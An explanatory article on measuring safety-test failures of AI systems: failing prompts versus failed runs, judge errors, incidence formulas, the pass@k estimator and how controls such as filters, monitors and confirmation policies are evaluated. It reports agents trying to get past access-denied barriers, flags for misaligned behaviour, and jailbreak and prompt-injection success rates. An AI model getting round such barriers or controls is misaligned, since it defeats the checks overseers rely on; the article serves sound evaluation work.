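# Measuring the failures that remain after AI safety controls: failing prompts, failed runs and before-and-after comparison

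## How a safety test produces its numbers

In a safety test, testers give an AI system a fixed set of requests, record what it does with each, and count how often it does something it should not. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside evaluators run them to check the developers' claims. Many tests also check whether a protective measure works, by comparing the counts for the same requests with and without it.

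AI systems don't always respond to the same request in the same way, and protective measures seldom stop every failure, so the counts need careful reading. Readers usually want to know how widespread failure is across the requests, how much the measure changed it, and what still goes wrong with the measure in place. The answers come from a table with a row for each request and a column for each attempt at it.

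### The parts of a test

A *prompt* is one fixed test item. For a chatbot, it is a request, such as a question about making a weapon. For an agent, a model that uses tools to do a task over many steps, it is the task plus its starting environment (the mailbox, files and accounts the agent starts with). A *run* is one complete execution of the system on one prompt. A *test round* is a full pass over the prompt set in one configuration, with a stated number of runs per prompt, so 100 prompts with five runs each make 500 runs. A *control* is any measure meant to prevent failures, from safety training to a blocked network connection.

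A *failure* is a run that does not meet the stated safety criterion, and the *judge* is the person, program or model that labels each run as failed or not. Laboratories use different terms. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls a prompt a "task", a run a "trial" and a judge a "grader".

A test's failure count depends on how testers define failure. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested two small models on 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a collection of requests whose risk categories come from regulations and policies. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the responses under five labels. Three of the labels counted as failure: harmful content, not backing out of a harmful task, and garbled text containing harmful material. Safe answers and pure gibberish did not count. This choice is defensible,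 but it means that a model that produced only gibberish would have no recorded failures.

A program, a model or a human expert can judge the result of a test. A program can check facts about the environment quickly, and it gives the same verdict every time. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent announces a successful booking, but what matters is whether the database contains a reservation. Likewise, when an agent reports that it deleted nothing, a program can check whether that is true. A model can judge free text, where a program would need an exact pattern to match, but the model's verdicts can vary and need checking against people's. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

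Researchers can measure how often a model judge disagrees with a human by having both label the same responses. Broadwater and Broadwater report that one of them labelled 200 of the AIR-Bench responses without seeing the judge's labels, and that the two sets of labels agreed on 80% of them. The judge caught 76% of the responses that the human called failures. If that rate holds for the whole data set, the judge mislabelled about a quarter of the failures a person would have found, and those errors are in the data before any statistical analysis.

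### Why the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking a token, and repeating. When the temperature setting is above zero, the pick is partly random. If the opening of a response leans towards refusing or helping, it influences the rest of the response.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across their five runs. These figures include changes from refusal to partial answer, so the share that changed from refusal to compliance must be smaller. All four models were small, at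 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may well be more consistent.

At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory five runs should give five identical answers. In Larsen's data, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts still received mixed labels. On a programming blog, Willison (2025) relays an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab: servers process many users' requests together in batches, and batch size changes with the load. Batch size affects how the arithmetic rounds, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model takes.

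Some of the remaining variation comes from the judge rather than the tested model. For Qwen 2.5, one of the four models, Larsen found 154 prompts whose five answers matched character for character, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. The same check on Llama 3.1 found one such prompt in 643.

Agents add more sources of variation. Each tool result joins the text that the model reads before its next step, so a small early difference leads to a different command, then a different result and eventually a different plan. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents the same 500 software problems ten times. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One agent, at temperature zero, solved 19.8% of the problems on its worst pass and 25.2% on its best. These tests measured skill rather than safety,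 but the mechanism does not depend on what a test measures.

Computing resources also affect the results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) varied only these resources and kept the model, the tasks and the surrounding software constant. From the tightest resource setting to the loosest, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points and the rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. A crash lowers the agent's score in a test of skill, but in a safety test it can make the agent look safer than it is, because a run that ends before the dangerous step contains no unsafe action.

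### The table of results

In an invented test of an office agent, the safety criterion is that the agent must get the user's approval before spending money, sending documents outside the company or deleting files. The test has four prompts, each run five times, and the first round has no safety control.

| Prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
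| A. Deal with an overdue invoice | failed | failed | ok | failed | failed | 4 |
| B. Share a contract with a colleague | ok | ok | failed | ok | ok | 1 |
| C. Tidy a shared folder | ok | ok | ok | ok | failed | 1 |
| D. Find a room for a meeting | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok | 0 |

For the second round the testers add a control, an instruction to ask the user before any such action, and change nothing else. (A before-and-after test of this sort, with the control as the only difference, is a matched comparison.)

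| Prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Deal with an overdue invoice | ok | failed | ok | ok | ok | 1 |
| B. Share a contract with a colleague | ok | ok | ok | failed | ok | 1 |
| C. Tidy a shared folder | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok | 0 |
| D. Find a room for a meeting | ok | ok | ok | ok | failed | 1 |

Such a table gives several totals. The number of failed cells is the number of failed runs, which is 6 of 20 without the control and 3 of 20 with it. The number of rows with at least one failure is the number of failing prompts, which is 3 of 4 both with and without the control. The total at the end of each row is the number of times that prompt failed. Each column shows what testers would have seen if they had run every prompt only once. Without the control, they would have seen one failing prompt in any of the first four columns and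 two in the fifth. The table cannot give the number of prohibited acts, because an agent that paid three invoices in a single run still fills only one cell. Counting acts requires the records of the runs.

Broadwater and Broadwater built a real pair of tables like this. They ran each of 313 harmful requests from another collection, StrongREJECT, on one model 25 times with a short safety instruction and 25 times without it. In their notation, the cell $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if run $j$ of prompt $i$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. Each cell in row $i$ has the same unknown chance $p_i$ of being 1, which is the prompt's *failure probability*. This probability may change if the model, its settings or the judge changes.

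A few runs give only a rough estimate of $p_i$. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will show exactly one failure in five runs about 20% of the time, and a prompt that fails half the time will do so about 16% of the time, so prompt B in the first table could easily have either failure rate. The calculation also assumes that runs do not influence one another, so testers of an agent must restore the mailbox and the files before every run.

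Real tables also have gaps. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems, which leaves 23 rows missing. Single cells go missing when a run crashes or the model returns an error, and testers must then decide what to write in them. Broadwater and Broadwater counted such cells as non-failures. This hardly affected their results, since the worst-affected round had 40 errors in 28,470 runs. At the 5.8% error rate that Anthropic saw under tight resource limits, it could matter a good deal, and a third mark for "no result" would be safer.

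### Where controls act

Controls work at different points between a user's request and its effect on the world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, covers most of the kinds of control in use.

Safety training changes the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra on adversarial requests, among other things, and the effects of that training remain in any product that uses the model. An instruction is part of the text that the model reads. Astra's "confirmation policy" is an instruction that tells the agent when it must stop and get the user's approval, for example before some purchases. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow this policy, so the policy's effect depends on the training as well as the wording.

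A filter acts on what goes into the model or comes out of it. Astra's filter has two tiers. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model examines those and blocks high-risk responses. For some higher-risk uses, additional classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it generates an answer and can pause the answer for another check.

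Agents also need controls on their actions. A confirmation step in the software holds back a payment or command until someone approves it, whether or not the model asked for approval. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model can review and approve certain commands that would run outside the agent's enclosed workspace. Other controls restrict the agent's environment, such as its network access. OpenAI ran one hacking benchmark, ExploitGym, entirely offline, partly to make it harder to escape the test environment.

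Two other controls are harder to capture in a table of runs. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions as it works and can pause or end the conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. If the criterion forbids the action, a run stopped too late still counts as failed. Account enforcement acts on the user, through reviews that consider an account's behaviour over time, so a test that starts every run with no history will capture little of its effect.

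### The bare model and the deployed system

Some tests deliberately leave out nearly all of these layers. OpenAI tested how Astra handles disallowed content and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals), and whether it respects restrictions. It ran these tests without the safeguards that surround Astra in use, to check the model's own behaviour. In tests like these, "before" and "after" usually mean an older model and a newer one. When agents met a barrier such as an access-denied error, the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get past it in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. The gap reflects everything that changed between the two models, so it can't be attributed to any single safety measure. Customers also shouldn't expect to see the 19% rate in use, because OpenAI thinks that other controls would plausibly stop many of these attempts.

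Even a bare agent needs software around the model to call tools and pass back the results. Anthropic points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and that software together.

Other tests test the system as users would encounter it, or close to it. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that the system refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse. This figure includes both outright blocks and answers without real substance. It shows how much gets through, but doesn't separate the model's own refusals from the filter's blocks. To measure what one layer contributes, testers have to run the system with that layer off and then on, keeping everything else the same. "Before" and "after" then refer to two configurations of one model.

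OpenAI tested Sol and Astra with and without the confirmation policy, on office tasks it designed to invite mistakes such as unauthorized payments and data leaks. With the policy, Sol's rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI labels the results without the policy "Base Model", although Astra had already been through its safety training. Astra's 3.4% is therefore the "after" figure when comparing Sol with Astra, but the "before" figure when measuring what the policy adds.

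## Prompt-level incidence: the share of prompts that fail at least once

In the office-agent test, three of the four prompts failed at least once in five runs, so the *prompt-level incidence* at 5 runs is 75%. Incidence at $k$ runs is the number of prompts that fail at least once when each is run $k$ times, divided by the total number of prompts. A prompt that fails once counts as much as one that fails every time, so incidence measures how widespread failures are across prompts, not how often each prompt fails.

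Testers often want to know what share of prompts fail at least once. Each failing prompt is a situation in which the system can do something it shouldn't, and developers tend to investigate failures prompt by prompt. But the measured share depends on how many times the testers run each prompt.

### The formula

Prompt $i$ has failure probability $p_i$, so a single run passes with probability $1-p_i$. If the runs are independent, their probabilities multiply, and all $k$ runs pass with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains, $1-(1-p_i)^k$. Averaging this over all $M$ prompts gives the expected incidence:

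$$I(k)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

"Expected" means the average over many repetitions of the whole test, and the result of any single test will be somewhat above or below it. With one run per prompt, the expression in brackets is just $p_i$, so incidence equals the run-level failure rate. The two measures differ from the second run onwards.

Runs may not be independent (one can influence another) even when testers restore an agent's mailbox and files before every run. For example, if a server stores its answer to a request and returns the same text each time, five runs contain no more information than one. The formula also requires $p_i$ to stay constant, but it may change if a provider updates the model during the test. Links between different prompts are less of a problem. If two similar requests tend to fail in the same test round, results vary more from round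 to round, but the expected incidence doesn't change.

### Why more runs find more failing prompts

Suppose that every prompt in a set fails 1% of the time.

| Runs per prompt | Expected incidence | Expected run-level failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1% |
| 25 | 22.2% | 1% |
| 150 | 77.9% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1% |

The system is the same in every row. A tester would correctly report that about one prompt in 20 fails at least once after making 5 runs per prompt, and that more than three in four do after making 150.

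Incidence climbs less steeply when failures are concentrated on a few prompts, because most of the extra failed runs are on prompts that have already failed. If 1% of the prompts failed every time and the rest never failed, the run-level failure rate would still be 1%, but incidence would stay at 1% regardless of the number of runs. For a given average failure probability, incidence is highest when all prompts have the same probability.

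The ranking of two systems can therefore reverse as $k$ grows. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) illustrates this with two invented sets of three programming problems. The chances of solving them are 0.1%, 70% and 90% in one set and 5%, 10% and 25% in the other. If we treat these as the failure probabilities of two systems instead, the expected incidence at 1 run is 53% for the first system and 13% for the second. At 5 runs it is 67% and 47%, and at 20 runs it is 67% and 84%. The first system has two prompts that usually fail and one that almost never does, so more runs add few new failing prompts. Each of the second system's prompts fails at most a quarter of the time, but all three will probably fail at least once given enough runs.

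### Five runs against 150

Broadwater and Broadwater measured this effect on the 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts. They ran every prompt five times on each of two models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3n E4B, and then did a separate round with 150 runs per prompt. The temperature was 0.2 throughout.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Run-level failure rate, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
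| Run-level failure rate, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Failing prompts, 5 runs | 771 (13.5%) | 84 (1.5%) |
| Failing prompts, 150 runs | 1,554 (27.3%) | 290 (5.1%) |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150-run round | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The run-level failure rate barely changed because the small round's 28,470 runs per model were already plenty for estimating an average. But the number of failing prompts doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. A test with five runs per prompt can therefore estimate a model's failure rate well while missing at least half of the prompts on which it can fail.

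A *hidden failure* is a prompt that can fail but did not fail in any of its runs. The last row of the table shows how many hidden failures the longer round exposed. There are probably more, because a prompt that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has an 86% chance of not failing in 150 runs.

The share of prompts that fail at least once also grows much more slowly than it would if all prompts were equally likely to fail. If every prompt failed 7.5% of the time, about 32% would fail at least once in five runs, and practically all would in 150. Qwen's actual figures were 13.5% and 27.3%, so its failures must be concentrated in a minority of the prompts.

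Because the two rounds were separate, a prompt could also fail in the small round and pass in the large one. Seven of Qwen's 771 failing prompts did so, as did eight of Gemma's 84. Chance can explain this. A prompt that fails 0.5% of the time has a 2.5% chance of failing at least once in five runs and a 47% chance of passing all of the next 150, so among several hundred such prompts, a few will fail in the small round and pass in the large one.

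Two other papers describe the same pattern. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), every model scored well on safety in a round with few runs per prompt at temperature zero, and for several models a large majority of prompts had no failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), an earlier paper by Keita Broadwater, reports harmful responses at every temperature tested and warns that three or fewer runs per prompt do not guarantee failure-free behaviour.

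### Judge errors in long tests

When the judge wrongly flags safe answers, it inflates incidence, and the effect grows with the number of runs. Suppose the judge flags one safe answer in 1,000. A prompt that never fails then has a 0.5% chance of being counted as failing at 5 runs and a 13.9% chance at 150. Missed failures lower incidence, but more runs partly offset this, because the judge will usually catch at least one failure from a prompt that fails often.

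This matters for the hidden failures in the table because some of them may be based on a single flagged response out of 150. Broadwater and Broadwater also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.598 for the human check of their judge described earlier (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The human agreed with the judge on 81.1% of the responses it called failures.

That last figure may not hold in the full experiment. The judge flagged at least 89 of the 200 responses in the check (about 45%), but only 7.5% of Qwen's responses and 0.63% of Gemma's in the experiment. When real failures are that rare, even a few false alarms can make up a large share of what the judge flags. The human also found failures among responses the judge passed, including 19 of the 100 it labelled safe and coherent, so the true number of failing prompts could instead be higher than the table suggests.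 A person could resolve much of this uncertainty by reading the flagged responses for prompts that failed only once or twice.

Caution is also warranted because both models are small and the results come mainly from one collection of prompts. The researchers used a commercial provider and kept no record of the exact model version or hardware, so they can't show directly that the failure probabilities were the same in both rounds. The steady run-level rates suggest that they were, at least on average.

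### Choosing which prompts to run again

Qwen had 4,923 clean prompts, meaning prompts with no failure in five runs. Searching all of them for hidden failures by running each another 150 times takes 738,450 runs. Broadwater and Broadwater therefore asked whether the five-run results could show where to look.

The researchers trained a classifier to predict failures from the text of a prompt. Its inputs were a numerical representation of the prompt's meaning and 35 simpler features, such as length and readability. They divided the prompts into five groups, keeping prompts with the same intent together, and scored each group with a classifier trained on the other four. They did not use the results of the 150-run round for training. They then ranked the clean prompts by score and counted how many of the top tenth had failed in that round.

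For Qwen, 201 of the top 493 prompts (40.8%) had failed, 2.54 times the average of 16.0% for all clean prompts. For Gemma, 40 of the top 561 (7.1%) had failed, 1.87 times Gemma's average. The 95% confidence intervals for these ratios are 2.30 to 2.81 for Qwen and 1.34 to 2.36 for Gemma, so both rankings did better than random selection, though Gemma's advantage is much less certain.

A simpler rule did nearly as well. Ranking clean prompts by how close in meaning they were to the five nearest prompts that had already failed gave 2.40 times the average yield for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma. Testers could probably get most of the benefit this way without training a classifier. Putting the longest prompts first helped with Gemma (1.64 times) but was worse than random for Qwen (0.82 times). No formal tests compared the ranking methods, and the intervals leave out variation from retraining the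 classifier.

The ranking helps choose which prompts to test further when testing is limited, but it can't show that a prompt is safe. About three quarters of Qwen's known hidden failures, and four fifths of Gemma's, ranked outside the top tenth. The method also had few failures to find on StrongREJECT, the smaller collection of harmful requests. With a safety instruction in place, only two of 309 clean prompts failed later, and the ranking caught one of them.

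Targeted testing of this kind also complicates the incidence figure. If a tenth of the clean prompts have had 155 runs and the rest five, the share of prompts that have ever failed no longer corresponds to any single $k$. It is better to calculate incidence from the runs that every prompt received and list follow-up failures separately.

### Restating incidence at a common number of runs

The same problem arises when two test rounds differ in length. For their StrongREJECT test of Qwen, Broadwater and Broadwater reported results at both 5 and 25 runs. By StrongREJECT's own scoring rubric, the number of failing prompts out of 313 was:

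| | 5 runs | 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safety instruction | 34 | 50 |
| With the safety instruction | 8 | 16 |

If the testers had run each prompt only 5 times without the instruction and 25 times with it, they would have seen the number of failing prompts fall from 34 to 16, a drop of about half. With 25 runs in both conditions, the number falls from 50 to 16, a drop of about two thirds.

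Testers who have the result of every run can avoid this by restating the longer round at the shorter length. They could simply discard the extra runs, but that wastes data, and the answer would depend on which runs they happened to keep. A better method uses all of them. If a prompt had $n$ runs and $c$ of them failed, the estimated chance of at least one failure in $k$ runs is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

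The denominator, $\binom{n}{k}$, is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs. The numerator, $\binom{n-c}{k}$, is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs that all passed, and it is zero if fewer than $k$ runs passed. The fraction is therefore the share of possible $k$-run tests with no failures. Averaging the whole expression over the prompts gives the estimated incidence at $k$ runs.

The office-agent table gives an example for $k=2$. Five runs contain 10 possible pairs. Without the control, prompt A passed only once, so every pair includes a failure and its value is 1. Prompt B passed four times, and those four runs form 6 pairs without a failure, so its value is $1-6/10=0.4$. Prompt C also has a value of 0.4, and prompt D, which never failed, has 0. The average is 0.45, so incidence at 2 runs is 45%. With the control, three prompts failed once each, so the average is 0.30 and incidence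 falls to 30%, but at 5 runs incidence is 75% with or without the control.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced this estimator to measure how often a model writes a correct program, and proved that it is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. It is unbiased because any $k$ of the $n$ runs make up a fair $k$-run test, and the estimator averages over all such tests.

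Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed failure rate $c/n$ into the earlier formula in place of $p_i$ gives estimates that are too low on average. For a prompt that failed in 2 of 25 runs, this substitution gives a 34.1% chance of at least one failure in 5 runs, and the estimator gives 36.7%. The gap is small for one prompt, but the bias is in the same direction for all of them.

To use the estimator, testers need the number of failures for each prompt, not just the total number of failed runs. If some runs crash, testers can give each prompt its own $n$, provided that every prompt has at least $k$ valid runs and that crashes are unrelated to failure.

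The number of runs, $n$, should count independent runs of the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations of generated code that set $n$ to the number of test cases for a single program instead of the number of separate programs the model wrote for the same prompt. A safety test would make the equivalent mistake if it treated 30 tool calls in one agent run as 30 runs. The calls aren't independent, because each follows from the ones before it. Thirty rewordings of a request aren't 30 runs of one prompt either, since each wording has its own failure probability.

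The estimator can only calculate incidence for the number of runs tested or fewer. Calculating incidence at 150 runs from a five-run test requires an assumption about the prompts that haven't failed yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses a related problem, predicting how risk grows as a model handles more queries. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates using extreme-value distributions, which describe the largest values in a sample. According to the paper's discussion, such forecasts depend on assumptions about how well the test queries represent later ones.

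### Pass@k and attack success

*Pass@k*, a measure used in tests of skill, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. It uses the same formula as incidence, with success in place of failure. Chen and colleagues report that their programming model solved 28.8% of problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100.

A high score means different things on the two measures, and not only because one counts successes and the other failures. One correct program among 100 helps a programmer only if something, such as a set of automatic tests, can identify it. A harmful run does damage even if nothing identifies it, as when an agent deletes the wrong folder once in 100 runs.

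The effect of $k$ on pass@k also depends on the temperature. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, because samples vary more at higher temperatures. More varied answers could also expose more failing prompts, so the gap between 5 and 150 runs in the AIR-Bench experiment might have been wider at a higher temperature.

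Security researchers use a similar measure, the chance that an attack succeeds within $k$ attempts. OpenAI's system card for Astra, for example, includes results from the company Gray Swan for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The US standards agency NIST also recommends repeating attacks, after early experiments on hijacking agents with malicious instructions. The average success rate in those experiments rose from 57% to 80% when the researchers tried each attack multiple times, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

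For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports a *worst-case defender success rate*. For a budget of $n$ attempts, the tested model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. If the attacker sent the same prompt every time, this rate would be 100% minus the incidence at $n$ runs. But the attackers in these tests read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. Later attempts therefore use different, probably better prompts, and their chance of getting unsafe help depends on what the attacker has learned, so the formula with a fixed $p_i$ doesn't apply.

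The attack program in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also adapts, using descriptions of how the model responded to earlier attempts. It stops at its first success or after 25 attempts, so the number of attempts depends on the results. This is a second reason the estimator can't be used. Results against adaptive attackers still depend heavily on the attack budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget.

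A per-query average can look far more reassuring than a worst-case rate. OpenAI reports that, averaged over queries, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attacks, which hide malicious instructions in something the agent reads. If each attack independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would get through at least once about 19% of the time. Real attacks vary in strength and build on one another, so this isn't a forecast for Astra, but it shows why comparing one system's per-query average with another's worst-case rate can't establish which is safer.

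For the same reason, readers cannot interpret an incidence figure without knowing $k$, the number of runs per prompt. Suppose all prompts are equally likely to fail, and a developer reports that 5% of them failed at least once. The failure rate per run is one in 20 if the developer ran each prompt once, but about one in 2,900 if the developer ran each prompt 150 times.

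## Events, failed runs and failing prompts: three counts that answer different questions

Incidence doesn't measure how often a failing prompt fails or how much the system does wrong each time. Two other measures cover these. The *run-level failure rate* is the share of all runs that fail. The *event count* is the total number of prohibited acts across all runs. For example, three unapproved payments in one run count as three events but one failed run.

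In symbols, let $e_{ij}$ be the number of prohibited acts in run $j$ of prompt $i$. The run is a failure ($Y_{ij}=1$) if $e_{ij}$ is at least 1. With $M$ prompts and $k$ runs of each, the event count $E$ and the run-level failure rate $R$ are

$$E=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{k}e_{ij}\qquad\qquad R=\frac{1}{Mk}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{k}Y_{ij}$$

The number of failed runs equals the number of failing prompts times the average number of failed runs per failing prompt. The event count equals the number of failed runs times the average number of acts per failed run. A control can change any one of these factors without changing the others, so the three counts don't always rise or fall together.

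Medical researchers face the same problem. Guidance on reporting harms in clinical trials separates the number of patients who had an adverse event from the number of events, because ten headaches could come from ten patients or from one. Longer follow-up also gives more patients time to have a first event, much as more runs of each prompt give more prompts a chance to fail at least once.

Some published rates use a unit smaller than a run. In its tests of long simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. Suppose there are 100 conversations with 20 model messages each, and 1% of the 2,000 messages violate the policies. Those 20 messages could come from 20 different conversations or all from one, so the share of conversations with a violation could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

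### Two controls with the same failure rate

A hypothetical test runs each of 100 prompts 10 times, for 1,000 runs per round. Without a control, 20 prompts fail five times each. The testers then try two controls separately. With control A, 20 prompts fail once each, and with control B, four prompts fail five times each.

| | No control | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing prompts | 20 | 20 | 4 |
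| Failed runs per failing prompt | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Failed runs | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Run-level failure rate | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Incidence at 10 runs | 20% | 20% | 4% |

Both controls cut the run-level rate from 10% to 2%. Incidence stays at 20% with A but falls to 4% with B. A developer who published only the run-level rate would make the controls look equal. Publishing only incidence would make A look useless, even though it cut the number of failed runs by 80.

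Different kinds of control could produce these patterns. A might be an instruction that the model usually follows, whatever the situation, while B might be a filter that detects 16 of the 20 dangerous situations and always misses the other four.

The event count can't be worked out from the table. If each failed run contained one prohibited act before the control and each remaining failed run contains five, there are 100 events both times, even though the number of failed runs has fallen by four fifths. This could happen if a control stopped minor lapses but not the runs in which the agent seriously misbehaves.

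Sorting events by severity makes the count more useful. When OpenAI simulated the use of its Astra model on internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for misaligned behaviour at severity 3 or above than Sol did on a matched set. If one task can receive several flags, the percentage drop in affected tasks may be larger or smaller.

### Forecasting incidents

A company that wants to forecast incidents should start from the run-level rate. If it receives 50,000 requests a month like those in the invented test, it should expect about 1,000 failed runs a month with either control. To forecast prohibited acts, it would multiply that number by the average number of prohibited acts per failed run.

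The forecast assumes that each prompt is as common in real use as in the test. If the company knows what share $w_i$ of its traffic resembles prompt $i$, it can replace the plain average with $\sum_i w_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the prompt's failure probability. This correction matters more for control B, whose four failing prompts make up 4% of the test. If such requests make up 12% of the traffic, the forecast rises from 1,000 failed runs to 3,000. With control A, tripling the share of any four failing prompts raises the forecast only to about 1,300.

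Safety test sets rarely resemble ordinary traffic, because testers choose hard cases. OpenAI built one of its main benchmarks around conversations that its existing models did not handle well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Multiplying such a rate by the number of real requests would probably greatly overstate the number of incidents.

### Users who try again

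A user who doesn't get what they want may send the same request again. The next table shows the chance of at least one failure when a user picks one of the 100 prompts at random and sends it repeatedly. The values come from the estimator for restating incidence at fewer runs.

| Attempts at the same prompt | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 10% | 4.0% |
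| 10 | 20% | 4.0% |

The controls are equally good for a single attempt, but after ten attempts this user is five times as likely to have seen a failure with A as with B. For a user who already knows which prompts fail, B is the weaker control, because a failing prompt produces a failure about half the time with B and only about one time in ten with A. If such prompts circulate online, B could be the worse control against the people who find them.

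Running each prompt more than ten times could also widen the gap in the table. Twenty prompts with one failure each is close to what we would expect if, under control A, every prompt had a 2% chance of failing in each run. About 18 of the 100 prompts would then fail in ten runs, nearly all of them only once, and new prompts would keep failing in further runs. Testers can look for signs of this by checking whether the same 20 prompts failed before they added the control.

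### Finding and repairing the cause

An engineer fixing the remaining failures will find control B's easier to study. Each of its four prompts fails about half the time, so it takes about two runs on average to see a failure. If a prompt passes ten runs in a row after the engineer makes a change, the change almost certainly had an effect, since an unrepaired prompt would pass all ten in only about one of every 1,000 ten-run sets.

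With control A, a failing prompt takes about ten runs on average to fail again, even if its true failure probability is the 10% observed. Without any repair, it would still pass ten runs in a row 35% of the time. To bring that chance below 5% for each of 20 prompts, the engineer would need 29 clean runs per prompt.

The number of failing prompts can differ from the number of causes. Twenty prompts may fail because of one ambiguous sentence in a payment tool's description, and one prompt may fail in two unrelated ways. Someone has to read the records of the runs to identify the causes. They also need the list of events, particularly if there are payments to reverse or people to notify.

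### The case for the run-level rate

Keita Broadwater argues for run-level rates in two papers from 2026. Companies send the same or similar requests to a model many times, so a rare failure will eventually occur. According to *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, what matters for deployment is therefore how often a failure happens under realistic use, not whether it can happen.

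Both papers use Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST), which borrows from reliability engineering, where engineers expose components to heat or high voltage so that weaknesses show up sooner. APST repeats each prompt many times and uses sampling temperature as the source of stress.

A calibration round used 100 runs per prompt at each temperature. The run-level failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The main comparison tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B) on about 225 AIR-BENCH prompts, five from each detailed risk category. Its conventional round used three runs per prompt at temperature 0. Its longer round used 100 runs per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, or 38,250 runs per model.

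The expected value of the run-level rate doesn't depend on the number of runs, so Broadwater could make fewer runs at high temperatures, where failures appear sooner, and still compare the results across temperatures. With incidence, the system could have looked safer at high temperatures just because it had fewer runs there.

The companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, describes a smaller set of about 90 prompts for the same comparison. It concludes that models that score similarly in a conventional test can fail at substantially different rates over many runs. This is plausible, because three runs give little information about any one prompt.

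The main objection is that an average doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts, as controls A and B illustrate. APST could fix this fairly easily, because it estimates a failure probability for every prompt before averaging. Publishing those estimates would show whether a 5% rate comes from a few prompts that nearly always fail or from many that rarely fail.

Other objections concern how precise and how meaningful the rate is. The companion paper acknowledges that it may understate its uncertainty if runs are not independent. The paper also counts every response as a failure unless the judge labels it safe and coherent, so gibberish counts as a failure. If the same rule applied in the calibration round, some of the rise in failures with temperature could come from garbled text. A company worried about harmful advice would want a separate rate for harmful advice alone.

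### The case for counting at least one failure

For persistent attackers and severe failures, many evaluators ask whether the system failed at least once. An attacker who gets a harmful answer on the hundredth try can still use it after 99 refusals, and an agent that erases a company's records has done the damage even if its next 999 runs are flawless. Evaluators may look for at least one failure across repeated runs of one prompt, different attacks on one scenario or a whole list of requests.

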